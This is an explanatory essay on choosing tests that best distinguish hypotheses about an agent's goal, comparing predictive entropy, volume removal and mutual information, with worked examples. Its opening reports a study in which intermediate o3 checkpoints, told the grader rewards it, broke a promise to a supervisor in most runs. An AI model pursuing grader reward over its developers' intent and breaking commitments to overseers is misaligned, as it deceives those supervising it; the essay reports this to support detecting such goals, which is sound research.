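# Choosing tests that separate goal hypotheses when the agent acts at random

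## Telling goals apart by testing an agent that acts at random

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Investigators cannot observe the goal directly, so they put the agent into different situations and watch what it does. This is difficult because different goals often lead to the same behaviour, and an agent that acts partly at random can behave differently on different occasions while pursuing the same goal. An investigator who can make only a limited number of observations needs to know in advance which situations are worth setting up.

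In a recent example involving language models, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied intermediate versions of o3, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Such a model might come to pursue either what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals lead to the same conduct, so an investigator could watch the model do thousands of ordinary tasks without learning which goal it has.

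So the team built a situation in which following the grader and following the developers lead to different behavior. They trained two copies of each version of the model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the second copy's documents, the roles are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding job in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although the job requires it. A model that follows the grader should break the promise more often in the first copy, and a model that follows its developers should break it more often in the second. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports about 300 runs per condition. For a version from late in training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and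 the second 9%, compared with 40% and 24% for an early version.

In preliminary experiments, the team tried a simpler design that changed the model's belief about only one party, but the results were ambiguous. If the documents say only that the grader likes a certain coding style, and the model adopts it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. For example, one model that the team had deliberately trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law prefers a style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model trying to follow EU law would have done the same, so the response could not distinguish the two goals.

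The percentages matter for another reason. The late version did not always do the same thing: in about one run in eight it kept its promise even though it had learned that the grader rewards breaking it. A single run could have misled the team, and a single run of the early version would have told them next to nothing. (Even the large gap is evidence only about the kinds of task they tested, and the team cannot rule out that something else in the documents favoured one party.)

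### Hypotheses, policies and tests

A *goal hypothesis* is a possible account of what the agent pursues that is precise enough to predict its behaviour. "The model wants reward" is too vague unless it comes with a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *test* is a situation in which the investigator places the agent to observe which action it takes.

The investigator starts with some credence in each hypothesis, runs a test and updates by Bayes' rule. If $p(h)$ is the credence in hypothesis $h$ before the test, and $\pi_h(a \mid t)$ is the probability that $h$ gives to action $a$ in test $t$, then after seeing $a$ the credence is

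$$p(h \mid a, t) = \frac{p(h)\,\pi_h(a \mid t)}{\sum_{h'} p(h')\,\pi_{h'}(a \mid t)}.$$

Suppose two hypotheses have credences 0.75 and 0.25, so the odds on the first are 3 to 1. In a test where the agent can go left or right, the first hypothesis gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.4. Seeing "left", which is twice as likely under the first, doubles the odds to 6 to 1, a credence of about 0.86. Seeing "right", which is three times as likely under the second (0.6 against 0.2), cuts the odds to 1 to 1, a credence of 0.5. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so seeing an action that is equally likely under both hypotheses leaves the credences unchanged.

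The denominator in Bayes' rule gives the *predictive distribution*, which is the action probabilities averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by how credible each is. An investigator who doesn't know which hypothesis is true should expect actions to follow this distribution. In the example, the predictive probability of "left" is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The average doesn't show whether the hypotheses disagree. If "left" had probability 0.7 under both, the predictive distribution would be the same, but the test would be useless.

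Most of the mathematics comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. Each hypothesis there is a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every state of the agent's world, and there is usually a continuum of them. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) set out the standard Bayesian form of the problem in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even after unlimited demonstrations, as they note, so no choice among the available tests will separate those functions.

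When tests can separate the hypotheses, the order of the tests matters. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the investigator picks a starting state, a human expert demonstrates from there, and the investigator uses the updated credences to choose the next starting state, until the budget for demonstrations runs out. The paper distinguishes wanting to know the reward itself, as when studying the motives of mice in a maze, from wanting a machine to do the expert's job. For the second purpose, the investigator can stop asking about a state once they know which action is best there, even if they do not know by how much. The purpose here is the first, because the question is what the agent is after.

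### Why the agent's actions vary

Some randomness comes from indifference, when two actions serve the agent's goal equally well. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) describes a 6-by-6 grid in which one square is a "jail" that the agent can enter but never leave. Once it is there, its four moves and the option of staying put all have the same result. The investigator wanted to learn how much the agent dislikes mud, water and lava elsewhere on the grid, but the agent acts the same way in jail under every hypothesis about those three.

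*Noisy choice* is different: one action is better and the agent sometimes takes the other. The usual model of this is the *Boltzmann policy*, which favours better actions exponentially:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$, the value of action $a$ in state $s$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ and acts optimally from then on (with later rewards usually counting for less). The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts entirely at random, and as $\beta$ grows its behaviour approaches the optimum. Physicists would call $1/\beta$ the temperature. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the same formula and interprets $\beta$ as the investigator's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

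With two actions, only the difference in their values counts. If "left" is worth 3 more than "right" and $\beta = 1$, the agent goes left with probability 0.95. At $\beta = 0.1$, a much noisier agent, the same difference gives only 0.57. Now let all $n$ actions have the same value $q$. Every term in the formula is $e^{\beta q}$, so each action has probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta q}}{n\,e^{\beta q}} = \frac{1}{n},$$

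and $\beta$ has dropped out. Equal values give a uniform policy at any temperature. A more careful agent makes fewer mistakes, but it is still tossing a coin between equally good actions. (A real agent might break ties by habit and always go left. The Boltzmann policy assumes that it does not.)

An investigator can learn from a noisy agent's errors because the agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of an error is a clue to how serious it is. This inference requires a value for $\beta$, which most of this literature assumes the investigator already knows. If the agent is instead choosing at random between equally good actions, its choices support no such inference, unless the actions are unequal under some rival hypothesis.

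In AI systems, randomness can also come from *deliberate sampling*. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it draws one at random. Operators control this with a setting also called temperature. The formula is the same as Boltzmann's, but it uses the model's scores for words, which need not reflect the value of an action for any goal. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the details passed to them. Both figures were lowest on deliberately vague requests with several valid strategies, at 0.79 and 0.52.

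Yagubyan also found that models got a task right 90% of the time when they called tools in a consistent order on it, and 61% of the time when the order was less consistent. Variation in the details had no detectable link with success. These results fit the view that much of the variation in details comes from indifference between equivalent phrasings, and some of the variation in tools comes from error.

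Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, does not make an agent repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems. One agent at temperature zero solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems across ten identical attempts at the benchmark. Rounding in the arithmetic, parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences grew into different solution strategies.

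Finally, *chance in the environment* can put the agent somewhere it did not choose, as when a tool responds late or a robot's wheel slips. Such events make a test harder to predict, but they do not bias the inference. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out that the probabilities of these events are the same under every reward function, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. This holds only if the investigator records what the agent chose to do. An investigator who sees only where the robot ended up must also account for the chance that the wheel slipped.

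### Measuring uncertainty in bits

To compare tests, an investigator needs a number for how uncertain an outcome is. The standard one is *entropy*, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined for a set of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that goes left with probability 0.8 has a lower entropy, −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) or about 0.72 bits, because its action is somewhat easier to guess. Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely. The five pointless options in the jail square have an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three modest requirements: the measure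 should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones, with the second weighted by the probability that it arises.

Entropy describes one distribution. To compare two, the usual tool is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log_2 \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

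In goal inference, the fraction inside the logarithm is the factor by which seeing action $a$ multiplies the odds on $P$ against $Q$, and one bit of evidence is one doubling of the odds. The KL divergence is the average evidence that a single observation yields for $P$ over $Q$ when $P$ is true. In the earlier example, where the hypotheses put "left" at 0.8 and 0.4, it is 0.8 log₂ 2 + 0.2 log₂ (1/3), or about 0.48 bits. If the second hypothesis is true, the average evidence in its favour is about 0.55 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite when $Q$ rules out an action that $P$ allows, because seeing that action once refutes $Q$.

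### Five tests

The rest of the discussion uses one example. An investigator has two goal hypotheses and considers them equally likely, the same uniform prior that Brown, Cui and Niekum start from. The agent can go left or right, and the investigator can choose from five tests.

| Test | Probability of "left" under the first hypothesis | Probability of "left" under the second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
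| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Test A uses the jail square. Under either hypothesis the agent chooses its action there by a fair coin toss, so the investigator cannot predict the action and learns nothing from seeing it, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

In Test B, the hypotheses predict opposite choices, as they were meant to in the promise-breaking task. The agent nearly always goes left if the first hypothesis is true and nearly always goes right if the second is, so one observation is almost enough to tell which is true.

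In test C the hypotheses make only slightly different predictions, perhaps because the two actions have similar values or because the agent is very noisy. A single action barely shifts the credences, and it would take many runs to tell a tendency of 0.55 from one of 0.45.

In Test D, the first hypothesis predicts that the agent is equally likely to go left or right, and the second predicts that it will go left almost every time. Going right is therefore strong evidence for the first hypothesis, while going left is mild evidence for the second. An investigator who discarded every test in which one hypothesis predicts random behavior would lose this informative test.

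Test E resembles the ordinary training task in which the grader rewards what the developers want. The agent will almost certainly go left, but neither action would favour one hypothesis over the other, since both give each action the same probability. A long run of "right" choices, however, would suggest that both hypotheses are wrong.

E is clearly a poor choice because its outcome is nearly known beforehand. A and B are easier to confuse because, before the test, an investigator who does not know which hypothesis is true finds the action about equally hard to predict in both. Some scores for choosing tests measure only that difficulty, so they don't distinguish randomness in the agent's action from disagreement between the hypotheses. Mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the randomness expected under each hypothesis.

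## Choosing the test whose outcome is least predictable

There is little point in running a test if its outcome is already obvious, so it seems natural to run the test whose outcome is hardest to guess. An investigator who follows this rule works out the predictive distribution for every available test and picks the test with the highest *predictive entropy*:

$$H_t = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid t)\,\log_2 \bar\pi(a \mid t), \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid t) = \sum_h p(h)\,\pi_h(a \mid t).$$

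In test B, the predictive probability of "left" is the average of 0.95 and 0.10, which is 0.525. That is nearly a fair coin, and its entropy is 0.998 bits. The same calculation for all five tests gives:

| Test | Predictive probability of "left" | Predictive entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.525 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.725 | 0.849 |
| E | 0.950 | 0.286 |

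The rule reasonably ranks test E last, but it also ranks B, the best of the five tests, below A, which is useless, and C, which is nearly useless. B's predictive entropy is only slightly lower than A's, but no improvement to B could raise it above A's. Even if the two hypotheses predicted opposite actions with certainty, so that a single run would settle the question, the predictive entropy would be exactly 1 bit, the same as A's.

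### Why no test can outscore a useless one

This is true for any number of actions. Take a test with $n$ actions and measure the KL divergence from its predictive distribution to the uniform distribution, which gives every action probability $1/n$:

$$D(\bar\pi \,\|\, U) = \sum_a \bar\pi(a)\log_2\frac{\bar\pi(a)}{1/n} = \log_2 n - H_t.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the predictive entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 n$. It reaches that limit only when the divergence is zero, that is, when the predictive distribution is uniform. If every hypothesis predicts a uniform choice, as in the jail square, the average of these predictions is uniform whatever the credences, so the test gets the highest possible score.

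An informative test can reach the limit only while the hypotheses' predictions happen to balance. Suppose the investigator runs test B once and sees "left". The credence in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to about 0.905. The investigator can now predict the result of a second run of B fairly well, so B's predictive entropy drops to 0.560 bits. Test A still scores 1 bit, and the gap between it and the informative tests widens as the investigator learns more.

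An investigator who follows the rule from the start will not get even that far. A and C begin with equal scores. If the investigator picks C, one run moves the credences to 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers C's own score to 0.9999 bits. From then on A is the only test with the top score, and because running it never changes the credences, it keeps the top score until the budget is gone. (Simulated investigators in gridworlds have got stuck on a single state in this way.)

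The number of actions also affects the score. Even a perfect test with two actions can score no more than 1 bit, while the five pointless options in the jail square score 2.32 bits. The investigator could reduce that entropy to zero by recording only that the agent stayed in jail, but they must already know that the five options are equivalent under every hypothesis. This is harder with a language model, which can phrase the same action in many ways. An investigator looking for unpredictable outcomes would tend to choose vague requests, like those on which Yagubyan's office agents varied most, even if the variation had nothing to do with the model's goal.

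### When the rule is exact

Statisticians know this rule as *maximum entropy sampling*, and under certain conditions it is the best possible rule. Sebastiani and Wynn (2000), in *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design*, derived it from an identity that splits the joint uncertainty about the hypothesis and the action in two ways:

$$H(h) + \mathbb{E}_h\,H(a \mid h, t) \;=\; H(a \mid t) + \mathbb{E}_a\,H(h \mid a, t).$$

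The left side is the investigator's present uncertainty about the goal plus the expected within-hypothesis entropy, which is the randomness that would remain in the action if the investigator knew the goal. The right side is the predictive entropy plus the uncertainty about the goal that the investigator expects to have after the test. Present uncertainty is the same whichever test comes next. If the expected within-hypothesis entropy is also the same for every test, the left side is constant, so each extra bit of predictive entropy lowers the expected uncertainty after the test by one bit. The rule then ranks tests exactly as mutual information does, because the two scores differ by the same amount for every test.

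Deterministic policies meet this condition. If every hypothesis predicts a single action for every test, the within-hypothesis entropy is always zero, and the investigator can be unsure of the action only because the hypotheses predict different ones. A very reliable agent is not enough, because a Boltzmann agent breaks ties at random however high its $\beta$. The jail square would therefore still get the top score.

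The other standard case is regression, in which the outcome is a number, such as a measured speed, and each hypothesis predicts it up to some noise. If the noise has the same distribution in every test, it adds the same entropy to each. *Notes on Maximum Entropy Design* (Wiens, 2019) lists further technical conditions, such as bounds on the entropies. Sebastiani and Wynn also showed that with two hypotheses and normally distributed noise, the best plan in every standard model makes all its observations at a single setting. For goal inference, this would mean finding the test where the two predictions are furthest apart and repeating it.

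Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* applies this strategy to a simulated star that wobbles because a planet orbits it. Ten evenly spaced measurements of the star's velocity, each with a typical error of 8 metres per second, left many possible orbits, which predicted similar velocities on some dates and very different ones on others. Loredo took the next measurement on the date with the highest predictive entropy, on the principle that "we will learn the most by sampling where we know the least". That measurement more than halved the uncertainty about the length of the orbit and cut the combined uncertainty about all three unknown parameters by a factor of about 5.8. Two more measurements, chosen in the same way, reduced the combined uncertainty by further factors of 3.9 and 1.8, much faster than randomly timed measurements would.

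That advice is sound here because the telescope's error was the same on every date. Loredo notes that it fails for instruments that count particles, unless a steady background is much larger than the signal, because the noise in a count grows with the signal. The brightest moments would then be the hardest to predict even if all the hypotheses agreed about them. *Rotating Stars and Revolving Planets* (2011) states the condition as noise that carries the same information under every hypothesis, and also treats it as constant across experiments. For goal inference, only the constancy across experiments matters. Tests A and E are each equally random under both hypotheses, but the agent's action has an entropy of 1 bit in one test and 0.286 bits in the other.

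The condition is easy to overlook because the rule is so intuitive. The abstract of *MaxEnt Queries and Sequential Sampling* (2000) states without qualification that the most unpredictable measurement yields the most information. The rule is still in use. *Understanding Exoplanet Habitability* (2025) applies it to decide where a fitted curve most needs new data, using the variance of the prediction as a rough substitute for its entropy.

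*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when the condition fails. Its algorithms chose which data points to have labelled to learn the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling, which picks the point whose label is least predictable, did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on that boundary. It was equivalent to mutual information on a dataset without noise, and it did just as well on many of the real datasets, which the team took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. The rule can therefore do well on many problems but poorly on one where some outcomes are much noisier than others. Goal inference is such a problem whenever the agent is nearly certain what to do in some situations and indifferent in others.

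### Volume removal in robot learning

Robotics researchers ran into the same difficulty with a different formula. They wanted a robot to learn how a particular person would like it to move, such as how fast or how far from obstacles. The robot shows the person several possible movements and asks which one they prefer. Here the robot is the investigator, the person is the agent, each question is a test, and each answer is an action. Each hypothesis is a set of weights on features such as speed and distance.

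A popular way to choose the questions was *volume removal*. The robot starts with a total credence of 1 spread over the hypotheses. After an answer, it multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability that this hypothesis gave to the answer, and it compares the new total with the old one. Before the usual rescaling, the credence left after answer $a$ is $\sum_h p(h)\,\pi_h(a)$, which is just the predictive probability $\bar\pi(a)$. The answer has therefore removed $1-\bar\pi(a)$. Since the robot expects answer $a$ with probability $\bar\pi(a)$, the expected removal is

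$$\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\,\bigl[1-\bar\pi(a)\bigr] = 1 - \sum_a \bar\pi(a)^2.$$

This score is one minus the sum of the squared predictive probabilities. Like predictive entropy, it depends only on the predictive distribution, so it does not measure whether the hypotheses disagree. Tests A to E score 0.500, 0.499, 0.500, 0.399 and 0.095, which gives the same ranking as before. With two actions, the two scores always rank tests in the same order, because both rise as the predictive probabilities approach one half. With more actions, they can rank some tests differently, but both are highest when the predictive distribution is uniform.

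Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, drew the awkward conclusion. Suppose the robot shows the person $K$ copies of the same movement and asks which is best. Every hypothesis gives each copy a probability of $1/K$, so the score is $1 - 1/K$, and no question with $K$ options can score higher. A question that cannot reveal anything about the person's wishes is therefore a global optimum. (The printed proof averages the squared probabilities over the hypotheses instead of squaring their average. The bound is the same, but only the squared average agrees with the formula that the robot computes.)

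The mistake is to leave out the rescaling. When the robot asks about two identical movements, either answer halves the credence in every hypothesis. This removes half of the "volume", but Bayes' rule then divides by the new total, which restores each credence to its original value.

Even when the options are not identical, volume removal tends to produce questions that people find hard. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and assigns equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would eliminate half of the possible speeds if the person always answered correctly. But a real person cannot see the difference and answers more or less at random.

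Volume removal had worked well in earlier studies, which is strange if its best-scoring question is worthless. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the computers never found that question. The score has many local peaks, and a search often stops at one of them. A question at a local peak can be much more informative than the one at the highest peak, so the method worked because the search was imperfect. A better search algorithm could therefore have made the robots learn more slowly.

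To compare volume removal with mutual information, the team simulated 100 people with randomly chosen preferences in four settings: an abstract control problem, a car on a road, a robot that throws an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. In each setting, both methods picked their questions from the same 500,000 random pairs of movements. The team measured how closely the inferred weights matched each person's true weights. The robot learned faster with mutual information in all four settings, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Mutual information also did better in the three settings where the team repeated the comparison without limiting the questions to a prepared list.

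The team also tried letting people answer "about equal". This helped volume removal considerably, because identical movements no longer produce a uniform distribution of answers. Under the team's settings, a person who sees two identical movements says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each movement 27% of the time. That question scores 0.642, which is below the maximum of 0.667 for three possible answers but still high for a question that reveals nothing. Mutual information still performed better than volume removal.

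The user study tests the method with real people, who may not answer according to the formula that the robot assumes. Fifteen people took part in the driving and throwing simulations, and twelve worked with a physical robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). With these questions, they also said less often that they could not tell the options apart, and the difference was significant in driving (p < 0.05) and throwing (p < 0.005). At the end, participants in the two simulations compared two movements, one based on what each method had learned about them, and significantly preferred the one from mutual information (p < 0.05). The groups were small, but the results favor the same method as the simulations did.

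### When to stop asking

Every question takes up some of the person's time, so the robot also needs a rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, measured on the same scale as information, and subtract it from the question's mutual information. The robot asks the question with the highest net value and stops as soon as that value is negative. Predictive entropy would not work here in place of mutual information. Test A would always score 1 bit, so an investigator who used predictive entropy would never stop as long as the penalty for a test was less than 1 bit.

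In the simulations, the team used a penalty that was lower for questions whose options differed mainly in one feature. They tuned its overall level on 100 simulated people and tested the stopping rule on 100 others. In all four settings, the robot stopped asking questions close to the point where the total information gained, minus the total penalty, was highest.

The team also offered a proof that the stopping rule is optimal. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that asking other questions first never makes a question more valuable. If no single question yields enough information to justify asking it, then no series of questions will either. This is correct for a list of questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when the robot chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose an opening question reveals which of two follow-ups the person can answer sensibly. The right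 follow-up yields 2 bits, and the wrong one gets a random answer. The opening question is worth 1 bit, and so is either follow-up if the robot asks it blindly. If a question must yield at least 1.2 bits to be worth asking, the robot stops without asking any. But the opening question and the right follow-up would together have yielded 3 bits, more than the 2.4 needed to justify asking both. The stopping rule is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can stop too early when one answer makes another question much more useful.

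The same problem invalidated another result in the 2019 paper, a guarantee that choosing the best question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) withdrew this guarantee because the diminishing returns of mutual information do not extend to questions that depend on earlier answers. It kept the stopping rule and its proof. Volume removal does have such a guarantee, but the 2020 paper points out that the guarantee concerns the volume before rescaling and so implies little about how much the robot learns. The paper also cites later research which found that the easy questions chosen by mutual information can lead people to think the robot has not understood something it has already learned.

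*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) still uses volume removal, both as a baseline for a newer method and to generate questions in which a person makes a series of linked choices.

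## Subtracting the randomness that each hypothesis expects

A test should reduce the investigator's uncertainty about the goal, so the direct way to score it is to calculate the expected reduction. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) used this idea to build a general measure of an experiment's worth, meant for experimenters who want to learn about the world rather than reach a decision.

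The investigator's present uncertainty is the entropy of their credences, $H(h)$. For each action the agent might take, Bayes' rule gives new credences, and these have an entropy too, $H(h \mid a, t)$. Nobody knows in advance which action will come, so the investigator averages over the actions, using their predictive probabilities as weights. The difference between the present uncertainty and this average is the *expected information gain*:

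$$I_t = H(h) - \sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid t)\,H(h \mid a, t).$$

In test B the investigator starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. With probability 0.525 the agent goes left, which raises the credence in the first hypothesis to 0.905 and leaves 0.454 bits. With probability 0.475 it goes right, which lowers that credence to 0.053 and leaves 0.297 bits. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.38 bits, so the investigator expects to gain 0.62 bits.

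A single result can still leave the investigator less certain than before. In the earlier example with credences of 0.75 and 0.25, seeing "right" made the two hypotheses equally likely and raised the uncertainty from 0.81 bits to 1. Averaged over all possible results, however, a test never increases uncertainty.

The measure also counts evidence that changes no decision. Suppose the credences are 0.9 and 0.1 and the investigator runs test C once. Neither result can change which hypothesis is more likely, so the run is no help to someone who only has to name that hypothesis. The expected information gain is small (about 0.003 bits) but positive, as it should be, because enough such runs could change which hypothesis is more likely.

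MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, applied the idea to machines that choose their own data. He showed that the score depends on what the learner is meant to find out, and derived a different score for each of three cases. All three scores assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, which he thought might be their main weakness.

### The same number from the agent's side

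Calculating the gain from its definition takes one Bayesian update for every possible action in every test. Tests A to E need only ten short calculations. With thousands of tests and a continuum of reward functions, the method takes much more work, and the entropy of credences spread over many dimensions is hard to compute. Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by rearranging the formula so that it contains only entropies of actions.

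The rearrangement starts from the probability that hypothesis $h$ is true and the agent takes action $a$. There are two ways to write it:

$$p(h)\,\pi_h(a \mid t) = \bar\pi(a \mid t)\,p(h \mid a, t).$$

This is Bayes' rule with the denominator moved to the other side. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\log_2 p(h) + \log_2 \pi_h(a \mid t) = \log_2 \bar\pi(a \mid t) + \log_2 p(h \mid a, t).$$

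The equation holds for every pair of a hypothesis and an action, so it also holds on average over all pairs, each weighted by its probability. With the signs reversed, each of the four averages is an entropy. The first is the present uncertainty about the goal, the second is the expected within-hypothesis entropy, the third is the predictive entropy, and the fourth is the uncertainty about the goal expected after the test. This is the identity that Sebastiani and Wynn used. Moving two of the terms across gives

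$$\underbrace{H(h) - \mathbb{E}_a H(h \mid a, t)}_{\text{expected information gain}} = \underbrace{H(a \mid t)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} - \underbrace{\sum_h p(h)\,H(a \mid h, t)}_{\text{expected within-hypothesis entropy}}.$$

For test B, the right-hand side is 0.998 minus the average of 0.286 and 0.469, which is again 0.62 bits.

Information theorists call this quantity the *mutual information* between the goal and the action. It is called mutual because the action reveals as much about the goal, on average, as the goal would reveal about the action. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule of choosing the query with the highest mutual information *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD. With the rearranged formula, an investigator can apply this rule using only the present credences and the policies, without trial updates, and then update once after seeing what the agent did.

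Machine-learning papers often call the randomness that remains under a given hypothesis *aleatoric* uncertainty, and the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right *epistemic* uncertainty. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) describes the overall uncertainty as the sum of the two. Predictive entropy measures that sum, and mutual information measures the epistemic part.

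### Disagreement as distance from the average

The name BALD suggests that the score measures disagreement, which is not obvious from a difference of two entropies. A third form of the score makes it visible. Take each hypothesis's policy, measure its KL divergence from the predictive distribution, and average the results by credence:

$$\sum_h p(h)\,D(\pi_h \,\|\, \bar\pi) = \sum_h p(h) \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid t)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi_h(a \mid t)}{\bar\pi(a \mid t)}.$$

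The logarithm of the fraction is $\log_2 \pi_h - \log_2 \bar\pi$. Averaged over hypotheses and actions, the first term gives minus the expected within-hypothesis entropy. The second term gives the predictive entropy, $-\sum_a \bar\pi \log_2 \bar\pi$, because $\sum_h p(h)\,\pi_h = \bar\pi$. The total is the predictive entropy minus the expected within-hypothesis entropy, which is the mutual information. In test B, the first hypothesis lies 0.650 bits from the average prediction and the second lies 0.591 bits from it, and their mean is 0.62 bits.

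This average is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* of the policies. Melville, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, defined it as both an average KL divergence and a difference of entropies. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016), which uses it to compare methods of mapping the large-scale structure of the universe, points out that it is also a mutual information. If we draw one of several distributions at random and then draw an outcome from it, the divergence is the information that the outcome carries about which distribution it came from. When an investigator watches an agent with an unknown goal, the distributions are the policies and the outcome is the agent's action.

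(Melville and colleagues call the divergence a true metric, but only its square root is one. Take three policies: always left, a coin toss and always right. The coin toss is 0.31 bits from each of the others, while they are 1 bit from each other, so the detour would be shorter than the direct route.)

The third form also shows when a test is useless. KL divergences are never negative, so their average is zero only if every hypothesis with nonzero credence has a policy identical to the predictive distribution. Mutual information is therefore zero exactly when all these hypotheses predict the same action probabilities, whether those are fair coin tosses, as in test A, or near-certainties, as in test E. A test with zero predictive entropy is useless too, because all these hypotheses predict the same action with certainty, but a useless test can also have the highest predictive entropy, as A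 does.

Some measures of disagreement lack this property. A common one is the rate at which two independently drawn predictors give different predictions. If each predictor samples its prediction from its own probabilities, the expected rate is $1 - \sum_a \bar\pi(a)^2$, which is the formula for volume removal. Two investigators who each simulated the jail square would disagree most of the time, even if they held the same hypothesis. Kirsch and Gal therefore group this rate with predictive entropy as a measure of overall uncertainty.

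### How high the score can go

A test cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so mutual information never exceeds $H(h)$, which is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. It also cannot exceed the predictive entropy, because it is calculated by subtracting from that entropy. The predictive entropy is at most $\log_2 n$ for $n$ actions. With two equally credible hypotheses, the limit is 1 bit, and a test reaches it only if no action is possible under both. With eight equally credible hypotheses and two actions, the uncertainty is 3 bits but the limit is still 1 bit per test, so an investigator needs at least three tests to be sure of the goal.

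Some readers will want to know what a given number of bits means for the chance of being wrong. Let $r = H(h) - I_t$ be the uncertainty that the investigator expects to have left, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the likeliest of $m$ hypotheses after the test is not the true one. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018) gives the standard limits:

$$\frac{r^2}{4(m-1)} \;\le\; \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{r}{2}.$$

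After test B, 0.38 bits of uncertainty remain, which puts the chance of error between 0.04 and 0.19. The exact figure is 0.075, down from 0.5 before the test. The paper stresses that these limits are loose and later proves tighter ones, but even the loose limits guarantee that the chance of error falls to zero as the remaining uncertainty does.

### The five tests again

| Test | Predictive entropy | Expected within-hypothesis entropy | Mutual information |
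|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| B | 0.998 | 0.378 | 0.620 |
| C | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| D | 0.849 | 0.643 | 0.205 |
| E | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

(All figures are in bits, and the last column comes from unrounded values.)

B, which predictive entropy ranked below A and C, now scores far higher than both. After one run of B that ends in "left", the score for a second run drops to 0.26 bits because less uncertainty is left to remove, but this is still higher than A's score, which remains zero.

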